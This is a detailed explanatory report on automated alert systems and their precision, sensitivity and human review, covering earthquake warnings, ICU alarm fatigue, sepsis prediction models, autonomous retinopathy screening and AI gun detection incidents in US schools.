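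The catalogue also lists earthquakes for which no alert went out, so seismologists can measure sensitivity as well as precision. Google has in effect been running a silent trial too, since its system has detected over 18,000 earthquakes but issued alerts for only about 2,000 of them. Google has halved the median error of its first magnitude estimate in three years, from 0.50 to 0.25, partly through such comparisons.

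Engineers can also replay recorded data, as with the Turkish earthquake. They can change one rule, run years of old earthquakes through the software and count the errors. They can add the Nevada failure to these tests, which matters because clean recordings alone would never have shown what happens when a communications link breaks. Replay is less useful for testing very large earthquakes, where a missed alert is most harmful, because they are so rare that even a complete archive has few of them.

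Replay cannot show how people respond to a warning. For evidence of that, Mousavi relies partly on videos from Venezuela in which the alert sounds 20 or 30 seconds before the shaking. He considers them some of the most robust evidence that the system worked as expected, although people whose phones did not sound an alert could not have filmed one.

Outsiders can check a warning system against a good earthquake record only if they can also see the alerts. Anyone could look up the size of the Turkish earthquake in the catalogue, but only Google knew how many phones had received which message. In 2023 the company told the BBC that the system had "performed well". BBC reporters spent months in the affected towns looking for somebody who had received a Take Action alert before the first earthquake, and found no one. The figure of 469 came out more than two years later. The BBC also asked how the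 system had performed in the 2025 Myanmar earthquake, but had received no reply when it published.

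## Hospital alarms and sepsis alerts

A monitor beside an intensive-care bed can sound an alert every eight minutes, while a phone in California sounds an earthquake alert a few times a decade. Both do so without human review. Hospitals are therefore a better place than earthquake zones to study how receiving false alerts all day affects people. Hospitals also have a trained person close enough to the patient to check, which most recipients of automated alerts lack.

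### Two and a half million alarms in a month

A bedside monitor tracks heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen, and raises an alarm when a reading crosses a set limit or its software recognises a dangerous heart rhythm. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) recorded every alarm at the 77 beds of five adult intensive-care units in San Francisco throughout March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages on a screen, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 a day for each occupied bed.

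Four nurse scientists examined the 12,671 alarms for six serious heart rhythms, comparing the heart trace with blood pressure and other signals. They judged 88.8% of the alarms false, a precision of about 11%. The false share was 67% for asystole, where the heart has stopped, and 32% for ventricular fibrillation, a lethal quivering of the heart. Movement causes many of these errors. A patient brushing their teeth can produce a trace that looks like a lethal rhythm in six of the monitor's seven views of the heart, while the seventh shows a normal beat.

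One patient accounted for 5,725 of the 12,671 alarms. This patient's heart signal was weak in six of the seven views, so the software missed beats that it could have found in the seventh. The 88.8% figure therefore comes from one month in one hospital and largely reflects one patient. The study also could not measure sensitivity, because the nurses examined only alarms.

Many true alarms were also useless. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast rhythm that can kill, but guidelines advise treatment only if it lasts at least 30 seconds. Drew and colleagues counted 168 true ventricular tachycardia alarms, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device ended every episode. Only 12 were for episodes that lasted that long. All 12 episodes were life-threatening, and they occurred in six patients. A nurse who ignored every ventricular tachycardia alarm that month would have been right almost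 every time, but would have missed the life-threatening episodes in those six patients.

The hospital had added to the noise by changing the breathing-rate alarm from the manufacturer's default, a silent message, to two beeps. Alarms for breathing rate and for pauses in breathing came to 79 per bed per day. The researchers often saw a flat breathing trace in patients who were breathing adequately, some of them on a ventilator.

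### Do nurses slow down?

Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. They counted an alarm as useless if it was wrong or if it called for no treatment or consultation. 87% of alarms in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward were useless. They also timed how long a nurse outside the room took to come in or look through the window after a potentially critical alarm.

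| Useless alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three quarters within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three quarters within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

In intensive care, the typical response took ten times as long after 80 useless alarms as after few or none, although the figure for 80 is based on only 27 alarms. On the ward, the median response time barely changed, and the difference was in the slowest responses.

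This looks like alert fatigue, but the study can't establish that because the researchers didn't assign nurses to patients with frequent or infrequent alarms. A patient whose monitor sounds constantly may have a nurse who is busy with somebody else, or a parent at the bedside who would call for help. Bonafide and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small to adjust for workload or severity of illness. Even if the useless alarms did cause the delay, the nurses may simply have learned that this patient's sensor was unreliable. The students in Manzey's chemical-plant experiments responded less often for the same reason, and this was close to the best policy.

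The same group then did a larger study, *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms in a Children's Hospital* (Bonafide, Localio and colleagues, 2017), which covered 551 hours, 38 nurses and 100 children. According to *Study*, in Becker's Hospital Review, only 50 of 11,745 alarms needed action, and the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. This time the researchers could adjust for other factors, and the number of recent useless alarms no longer predicted response time. Nurses came within about a minute when the monitor signalled a lethal rhythm and sooner if the patient had already needed help, but their responses slowed by about 15% with each hour of the shift.

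A Swedish study, *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025), also found little effect. It logged 396,011 alarms in three emergency departments. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. An extra 128 alarms an hour, which would roughly double the load in the two busier departments, was associated with a one-second increase in confirmation time for high-severity alarms. For low-severity alarms, the same increase in load would add nearly half a minute. However, confirmation time doesn't show whether staff looked at the patient, and someone who silences alarms by reflex would have very short confirmation times.

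The evidence that false alarms slow nurses down is weaker than the reputation of alarm fatigue suggests, but there is much less doubt that staff miss alarms and that patients die as a result. PSNet cites a *Boston Globe* investigation that attributed more than 200 deaths over five years to failures to heed monitor alarms. After one death in 2010, nobody on the unit recalled hearing the repeated low-heart-rate alarms that preceded it, and federal investigators called this alarm fatigue. Such a death shows that the alarm went unanswered, but not that fewer false alarms would have saved the patient. To test that, researchers would have to reduce the alarms on some wards and not others, and count the missed emergencies. They would also have to agree on what to count, and *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) reports that there is still no consensus on how to measure alarm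 fatigue.

### Warnings that doctors click away

Overrides are easier to study in prescribing software because it logs every one. When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks it against the patient's allergies, other medicines and kidney function, and may show a warning. The doctor can usually dismiss the warning and continue with the order.

*Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed the published studies and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts.

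An override rate alone is a poor measure of the warnings' quality. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, examined 157,483 warnings, of which doctors had overridden 53%. The researchers then reviewed a sample of the patients' records and judged 53% of the overrides appropriate (the two figures match by coincidence). The share judged appropriate was 92% for allergy warnings but only 12% for warnings about doses in patients with poor kidney function.

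A doctor can have good reason to override a true warning, because the doctor may know better what it means for the patient. Two drugs may interact, but the doctor already knows this and has ordered blood tests to watch for trouble. A recorded "allergy" may have been an upset stomach ten years ago, and the patient may have taken the drug safely since. The kidney figures, however, show doctors dismissing warnings they needed.

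PSNet describes a teenager in hospital who received 38 times the intended dose of an antibiotic, in large part because colleagues had advised the ordering doctor to "just ignore the alerts". That advice may well have been sound for the average warning on that system.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs. Early antibiotics save lives, but the first signs look like those of many other illnesses. Sepsis alert software has to predict which patients are about to become very ill, which is harder than detecting a reading outside set limits.

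Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, a sepsis detector from the electronic records supplier Epic Systems. It computes a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes. Epic measured its accuracy at 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and measured 0.63.

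At the threshold Michigan Medicine used, Epic's sepsis prediction model flagged 18% of all hospital stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives the precision as 12%. An alert could have made the most difference for patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time. The study found that the model flagged 183 such patients, or one for every 38 stays flagged.

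Epic disputed the study, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It said Michigan's low threshold suited a team trying to flag as many possible cases as it could, and that a higher one would be right for doctors and nurses on the ward. But the model would have missed even more sepsis cases at a higher threshold, so Epic's reply doesn't answer the main finding.

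A better explanation for the gap comes from one of the Michigan researchers, who said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of when sepsis begins, according to IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had relied on billing codes, which he thought were too imprecise to mean much to a patient.

The first version also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the model was partly detecting the doctor's suspicion. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases overall, 63% when it had only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% when it had only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. Alerts that arrive after the doctor suspects sepsis can improve a model's validation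 results without helping patients. The same commentary reports that staff at one large hospital system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can retrain on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. They set the thresholds so that each version caught 60% of sepsis cases, and the second version did better at every site.

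| Test | Version | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Otles and colleagues, one health system | 1 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues, four health systems | 1 | 60% (fixed) | 7–14% |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues, four health systems | 2 | 60% (fixed) | 13–26% |

At a precision of 13% to 26%, staff examine four to eight flagged patients for each one who has sepsis or develops it during the stay. If an alert counts as true only when sepsis begins within the next 12 hours, staff handle 21 to 35 alerts for each true one.

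The 60% figure makes the model look a little better than it is. Epic advises ignoring the model's scores in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by the end of that hour. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model caught about 42% of the total. Many of them may have been obviously ill on arrival and so had less need of an alert.

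### Why hospitals test on their own patients first

The alert threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, in Atlanta. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore get far more or far fewer alerts than it expected. The first version varied even more, with accuracy in outside tests ranging from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026).

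Another problem is that testing a detector while it is sending alerts can make it appear more accurate than it is. Researchers usually count a patient as having sepsis if there are signs of organ damage and a doctor has ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to place those orders, so the patient then counts as a true case partly because of the alert. Wong and colleagues looked for this effect and found that recorded sepsis had not risen after the second version went live, which is reassuring. They would have preferred to test both versions without sending alerts, but the hospitals depended on the alerts.

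Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in and around Boston, did run a silent trial. It trained the second version on about 250,000 of its own patient visits, then used it to score every adult patient for almost six months in 2024 without showing the scores to clinicians. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compared the hidden scores with the outcomes of 198,494 visits. At a threshold that balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases with a precision of 11%. The median warning came 3.4 hours ahead.

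They also repeated the comparison with three official definitions of sepsis, one used mainly in research, one in rating hospitals and one in public-health surveillance. Depending on the definition, the same patients and scores gave between 2,366 and 5,832 sepsis cases and an accuracy between 0.85 and 0.94. A vendor and a critic could therefore honestly report different accuracies for the same scores by choosing different definitions.

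Measured accuracy depends just as much on which patients are included. Two thirds of the visits were by people who came to the emergency department and went home. Few of them had sepsis, and they are easy to tell apart from the very sick. Under the research definition of sepsis, accuracy was 0.89 for all patients but only 0.75 for those admitted from the emergency department, the patients a doctor might be unsure about.

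### Do sepsis alerts save lives?

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins University, asks a clinician to evaluate each alert and either confirm or dismiss it. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes how TREWS replaced a simpler alert at one Johns Hopkins hospital, a pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met a fixed list of criteria. Clinicians evaluated 89% of TREWS alerts and confirmed 38% of those, according to *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2022). That evaluation rate is unusually high for a hospital alert.

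*Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) covers 590,736 patients at five hospitals and focuses on 6,877 with sepsis whom TREWS flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower, or nearly a fifth lower in relative terms, among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

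*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025) treats this as rare evidence that an AI alert can improve outcomes, and *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the study a trial, but it was a cohort study that did not randomize which alerts got a prompt response. Clinicians may confirm an alert quickly when the signs are typical and the treatment is clear, and hesitate over a patient with a confusing illness who is more likely to die regardless of treatment. A well-staffed ward may both respond faster and give better care overall. Adjustment can account for these differences only to the extent that the records capture them.

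The study also compares fast responses with slow ones only among patients who had an alert, so at most it shows that responding fast is good. No statistical adjustment can show whether TREWS made anyone respond faster than they would have without it, because that requires a comparison group of patients with no alerts.

In the SCREEN trial, Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2024) compared deaths with sepsis alerts on and off among 60,055 patients on 45 wards of five hospitals in Saudi Arabia (*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*). The software used a rule anyone could apply by hand, issuing an alert if a patient had at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. At first it recorded alerts without showing them, and the researchers then switched them on for groups of wards in random order. Deaths in hospital within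 90 days were 15% lower with the alerts on, with a plausible range of 7% to 23%.

In a trial of this design, more of the later patients get the alerts, so anything else that changes over time can distort the result. SCREEN also ran through the first waves of Covid-19. The researchers adjusted for changes over time and for the pandemic, and the effect is large enough to take seriously. On the downside, emergency resuscitation calls went up with the alerts, and so did infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that tends to flourish after antibiotics.

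Even the much-criticised first version of Epic's model did some good in a small randomised trial. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, assigned 598 emergency patients in Cleveland to have its alerts shown or hidden. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, and spent more days alive and out of hospital. The alerts went to a pharmacist as well as the treating clinicians, and the pharmacist may have contributed as much to these results as the software.

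A machine-learning alert had a similar effect on how quickly patients received antibiotics in Thailand. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) describes a randomised trial at one centre there, in which 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under usual care. Faster treatment is a reasonable sign of benefit, but it doesn't show that fewer patients died.

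*Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* pooled 36 studies published up to the end of 2021 and estimated that sepsis alerts cut deaths by 29%. Only six of the studies were randomised, and the method used the results of the other 30 as its starting point, so their weaknesses also affect the estimate. SCREEN's 15% is probably more accurate. The pooled effect was smallest in intensive care, where the estimate was 10% and compatible with no effect, perhaps because staff there already watch patients closely.

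A sepsis detector with a precision of 12% can still be worth having. A false alert takes a few minutes of a clinician's time and sometimes leads to an unnecessary blood test or course of antibiotics, while a true one may save a life. The evidence for simple rules is at least as good as the evidence for machine learning, and no trial described here has directly compared their effects on deaths.

### Reducing the load

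The simplest remedy is to delay the alarm, because many problems correct themselves. *Improving Alarm Performance in the Medical Intensive Care Unit Using Delays and Clinical Context* (Görges, Markewitz and Westenskow, 2009) calculated from observed alarms that a 14-second delay would remove half of the alarms that staff ignored or that led to nothing useful, and a 19-second delay would remove two thirds. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue* (2026) found that 87% of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less. A delay also postpones the alarm for every real emergency, so it is better suited to dips in blood oxygen than to cardiac arrest.

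Hospitals can also adjust alarm limits to the patient. One patient in a study by Drew and colleagues had a long-standing irregular heartbeat that averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, and the monitor's upper limit was 130. The monitor issued an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days, most of them about a condition already known. Raising the limit to 150 and turning the irregular-rhythm alarm into a silent message would have stopped nearly all of the repeated alarms.

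A higher threshold increased the share of alerts worth sending in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues, 2012). The software flagged unusual treatment decisions after heart surgery, such as omitting a drug that similar patients had received. A panel of 15 specialists reviewed 222 of its alerts and judged between 25% and 66% worth sending, depending on the type of decision and how unusual it was. The share was highest for the strongest outliers.

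Removing useless alarms can greatly reduce noise. *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (Whalen, Covelle and colleagues, 2014) describes a heart unit in Boston that widened its heart-rate limits and dropped a category of low-level alarms that stopped by themselves. The unit converted the important alarms in that category into ones that a nurse had to answer. Audible alarms fell from 87,823 a week to 9,967. This was a before-and-after comparison on one unit, and only a far larger study could show whether such a change causes the occasional missed emergency.

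Tiered systems keep all the warnings but let only the most serious ones interrupt. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals whose prescribing systems used the same list of drug interactions. Doctors accepted 100% of the most severe warnings at the hospital that ranked them by severity, and 34% at the hospital that showed all warnings alike. The rate was 100% because doctors at the first hospital could not override these warnings and had to cancel one of the two drugs before continuing. They could still dismiss moderately severe warnings, but accepted 29% of them, compared with 10% at the other hospital.

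Sepsis software can suppress repeat alerts for a patient for a set time after each alert. Wong and colleagues calculated that an eight-hour pause would substantially reduce the number of alerts at all four health systems. Precision would remain low, because the first alert for each patient would be no more likely to be correct than before.

A more radical option is to replace alerts with a ranking of cases. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes a group at Carnegie Mellon University that checks up to five million public-health figures a day for outbreaks and reporting errors. Its three reviewers had been getting thousands of alerts daily. They stopped using the alerts and went back to browsing the data by hand, guided by hunches and the news, partly because when a day's alerts were uninteresting, they could not tell whether nothing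 was happening or someone had set the threshold badly.

The replacement ranks every figure by how far it departs from what was expected, with the most surprising first. Reviewers start at the top and stop when the items are no longer interesting. Over three months they recorded events 54 times as fast as before, finding up to 49 in a session instead of one or two. However, the earlier rate came from browsing by hand, because the reviewers had already abandoned the alerts. Joshi and colleagues also had no independent list of real outbreaks, so they could not tell from the faster rate how many events the reviewers still missed.

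A ranked list suits scheduled work. It could help a sepsis nurse decide whom to see first on a round, but it can't replace an alarm when a patient's heart stops. Computer-security teams have a similar overload of alerts, which the section on AI agents covers.

### A diagnosis with no clinician

In all these cases, a clinician reviews the alert before any treatment. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, since renamed LumineticsCore, which gives its result without a clinician's review. It detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes that can lead to blindness if untreated. Staff at an ordinary doctor's surgery photograph both eyes, and the software reports whether the patient has more than mild disease without an eye specialist looking at the pictures first.

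The trial behind this decision was stricter than anything Epic's model went through before hospitals adopted it. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care practices. Before the trial, the developers froze the software and set the accuracy it had to reach. Staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after a few hours' training. To establish the correct diagnosis, specialist photographers took wider images and a scan of each retina, and an independent reading centre graded them without seeing the software's result.

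Among the 819 people with complete results, sensitivity was 87% against a target of 85%, and the false-positive rate was 9%, where the plan allowed up to 17.5%. About a quarter of these people had the disease, partly because the trial had sought out people at higher risk, and roughly 73% of the positive results were true. If only one patient in ten had the disease, the same error rates would mean that about 51% of positive results were true.

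The FDA authorised the software only for adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and only with one model of camera. The agency advised against using it for pregnant patients or anyone with symptoms such as persistent blurred vision. A negative result means another screening in 12 months, and a positive one means a referral to an eye specialist, who examines the patient before any treatment.

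A person still checks every positive result from the retinopathy software, provided the patient keeps the appointment, but nobody reviews the negative ones. About one in eight people with the disease gets a false negative, and the next chance to catch it is a year away. This is tolerable because retinopathy usually develops slowly and many patients would otherwise not be examined at all. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, randomly assigned 164 young people to screening by the software during a clinic visit or to a referral for an eye examination. Everyone in the software group completed screening, compared with 22% of the referral group. Of those with a positive result from the software, 64% went on to see a specialist.

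### The FDA's rule on urgent alerts

Sepsis alerts leave hours at best to correct a mistake, compared with the weeks a specialist has in eye screening, and that difference matters under US regulation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians from medical device regulation if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

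The FDA explains how it applies this condition in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026. It regards software for time-critical decisions as a medical device because a clinician who must act at once is unlikely to have time for an independent review. The 2022 version gave an alarm for stroke or sepsis as an example. Putting a person's name and a "dismiss" button on the screen is therefore not enough to establish human control if that person has no time to review the alert.

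Earthquake alerts go out without human review because there is too little time for it. For hospital alert software, the FDA concludes that a shortage of time is also a reason for someone to examine the evidence before the software goes on sale. Its guidance is not legally binding, and it sets no minimum precision or limit on how many alerts a nurse may receive in a shift.

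## AI gun detection in schools

American schools can buy gun-detection software without anything like the FDA's scrutiny of medical software. Ken Trump, a consultant interviewed for *AI in School Security* (Igbonoba, 2025), calls the school safety market largely unregulated. A false gun alert can also do more harm than a false sepsis alert, which sends a nurse to examine a patient, because a police officer who responds to it may point a weapon at a teenager.

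### Two reviews and fifteen recipients

In 2023, Baltimore County, Maryland, introduced software from the Virginia company Omnilert that scans footage from schools' existing security cameras for guns. It was running in all 165 of the county's public schools by the following spring. State investigators put the number of cameras at 9,500, according to The Baltimore Banner, while the district says "over 7,000". The contract costs $2.6 million over three years.

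When an object's score passes the threshold, Omnilert's monitoring staff review the images first. Some districts do this review themselves, but Baltimore County budgets $560,000 a year for the company to do it (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). If the company's reviewer forwards the alert, the district's safety staff look at it and either validate it, which means notifying the police, or cancel it, after which no one should act.

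Principals, other school staff and some police employees receive the alert without waiting for the district's review. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes the copies sent to school staff as "for awareness purposes". Omnilert therefore reviews the alert before delivery, while the district's review is an override that its staff use after other people have already seen the picture.

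### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

Taki Allen, 16, was outside Kenwood High School with friends after football practice, eating a bag of Doritos and waiting for a lift home. The district and the police later published this timeline.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police department representative review the alert and cancel it |
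| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrives |

Allen saw about eight police cars pull up. Officers pointed guns at him, ordered him to his knees, handcuffed him and searched him. "The first thing I was wondering was, was I about to die?" he told a local television station, in an interview that Dirks quotes in *One Incident Shows How AI Still Isn't the Perfect Solution*.

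The district's review was correct and took two minutes. The first officer arrived six minutes after the principal's call and 17 minutes after the reviewers had found no threat. If Allen had been holding a gun and the reviewers had validated the alert at 7:06, an officer could have arrived at about 7:12, so the review would have delayed a six-minute response by two minutes.

### Why the cancellation did not stop the police

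Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. The cancellation came in a separate text message. The principal, Kate Smith, opened the alert on a phone, followed the link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Maryland's inspector general for education, whose office investigated the incident, concluded that someone zooming in like this could easily miss the cancellation. Smith told investigators that she noticed it only after she watched the video, tried to contact the safety staff and heard from the police that they had already cleared the school grounds.

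It was also unclear whether Smith was supposed to call anyone. According to an early news account, which the police union FOP Lodge 4 reposted as *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*, she "followed protocol" by alerting the resource officer. Eight days after the incident, the district said that administrators with concerns should contact its executive director of school safety or its executive director of schools. A principal who receives a picture of an apparent gunman "for awareness" will probably feel obliged to act, regardless of protocol.

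Training might have settled the question, but the investigators could not confirm how much Smith and her colleagues had received. Staff said administrators had attended in-person sessions before the system went live, but the district produced no attendance logs. The investigators found that the district had held only a few meetings on the alerts and had given no individual training.

The police department had the information it needed, because its representative had helped to cancel the alert at 7:06. But the first officer was responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon", which gave the officer no reason to ask whether anyone had already checked and dismissed a camera image. The department said its officers had acted "appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time", which may be true, but that information was already out of date when they set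 off.

### Findings and allegations

The inspector general's November 2025 report identified a structural weakness in addition to the overlooked message and the doubtful training. The district loses control of an alert once the police are involved, as WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* explains. School procedures also allowed staff to pass a cancelled alert to the police as a live threat.

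The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format, and hold joint training for school executives and police twice a year. The district said the report confirmed its own account and that it would adopt the recommendations. It had already retrained all its administrators that month. The app should make a cancellation harder to miss, but it won't help an officer who is answering a call from the precinct and not looking at the app.

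Investigators attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. They rejected the popular account that the software mistook a blue crisp packet for a gun. An Omnilert spokesman had blamed the lighting on the bag, among other problems with the image. Allen, who said police had shown him the picture, thought it looked like a bag of crisps.

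The report found no racial bias, on the grounds that the software examines objects and does not consider a person's race. Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, was not persuaded. A detector that does not consider race can still make more mistakes with some people than with others, for example if a camera shows less contrast between a dark object and a dark hand. Comparing false-positive rates between groups would test for this. Davis also asked whether the principal would have reported a group of white students, which no test of the software can answer.

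Allen and three friends sued on 17 November 2026. The defendants are Omnilert, the county, its board of education and individual school and police officials, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation*, a page by the students' lawyers. The complaint alleges that

- the software put the probability of a gun at 90%, and Omnilert's reviewers missed the error
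- Smith sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original alert, more than ten minutes after the cancellation, without checking whether it was still active
- officers handcuffed and searched all four teenagers unlawfully
- the district used the system with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts", a passage quoted by Griffith (2026), in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*.

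No court has ruled on these claims. The students want damages and an order barring the county from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. If the allegation about the screenshot is correct, it matters for the design of these procedures, because a screenshot doesn't change when the alert it came from is cancelled.

### What "fewer than 1%" measures

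Omnilert has sent Baltimore County's staff thousands of alerts, and the inspector general found that fewer than 1% of them required notifying the police. The lawsuit's claim that more than 99% were false positives is based on this finding but is not equivalent to it.

An alert can be correct about the object without requiring a police response. Some of the alerts were for replica weapons, and others, as Matthews notes, were for objects that deserved a closer look. Precision was below 1% if only alerts that needed a police response count as true. It was higher if every alert for something shaped like a gun counts, but the published figures do not include that number.

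The 1% also covers only the alerts that passed Omnilert's own review, which removed 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of every 10,000 flags, about 400 reached the district and fewer than four needed the police. The lawsuit's figure may therefore overstate how often the forwarded alerts were wrong, but it leaves out most of the software's mistakes.

The software's false-positive rate is probably tiny, and neither percentage measures it. If the "thousands" of alerts were 5,000 over two years, the software raised 125,000 flags before Omnilert's review, or roughly one for each of the 9,500 cameras every eight weeks. If it examined just one image a second, it would be flagging about one image in five million. Nearly all its alerts could still be useless, because so few images show a gun. On the same assumption of 5,000 alerts, the $560,000 a year for Omnilert's reviewers works out at about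 $9 for each flag they stop.

The figures also do not show sensitivity, because the inspector general counted only alerts. A silent trial would measure false flags well, but it would include too few real guns to show how many the software misses. To measure that, a district would have to stage tests in which people carry replica guns past its own cameras at different distances and in different light. Companies tend to publish total detections instead. ZeroEyes, a competitor of Omnilert, says it has detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years, but calculating precision would also require the number of false alerts, and calculating sensitivity would require the number of missed guns.

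The Maryland Center for School Safety (2025) is running a two-year study of weapon detection in the state's middle and high schools, which may provide better evidence. Its recommendations are due in December 2026.

### A clarinet and a missed pistol

At Kenwood, the district's reviewers correctly disagreed with the vendor's reviewer. At Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, the only human check before an alert went out was by reviewers at the vendor, ZeroEyes, who have military or police experience. On 9 December 2025, they wrongly confirmed an alert about a man in camouflage holding a suspected weapon like a shouldered rifle, and the school went into lockdown.

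An officer searched the classrooms and found nobody. Dispatchers then looked more closely at the image and told him that the weapon might be a musical instrument, according to The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025). The officer found a student in the band room who had a clarinet and was dressed as a soldier from a Christmas film for a themed dress-up day. He questioned the student and took no further action.

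The ZeroEyes reviewer had a difficult picture to judge because the boy was also wearing a tactical vest, a detail that WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025) took from the police report and that the school's letter to parents left out. But anyone at the school could have told the reviewer about the dress-up day. Local knowledge would have helped with other false alarms too. A Texas district using software from another company, VOLT AI, got alerts for a toy gun at a basketball game, a theatre prop sword and a rifle belonging to the colour guard, a team that performs with flags and dummy weapons. Reviewers at a company's monitoring centre are available day and night and have looked at many more guns than teachers have, but they don't know about local events such as a school play.

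Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union argues that when software has flagged a gun and reviewers know that seconds may matter, they will err on the side of calling the object a weapon. This is automation bias, and the urgency adds a strong incentive to confirm the alert. Omnilert's reviewers reject 96% of the alerts they see, so they are not simply agreeing with the software. Objects that really do look like guns are the most likely to fool them.

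At Kenwood, the correction came within two minutes but did not reach the officers in time. That failure is more dangerous for a student about to meet armed police than the one at Lawton Chiles, where the correction came late but reached the officer before he got to the student.

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot dead a 16-year-old classmate, Josselin Corea Escalante, in the cafeteria, wounded another student and then killed himself. The school's gun detection software, Omnilert, missed the gun and issued no alert before the shooting, so there was nothing for anyone to review, as with the Turkish earthquake.

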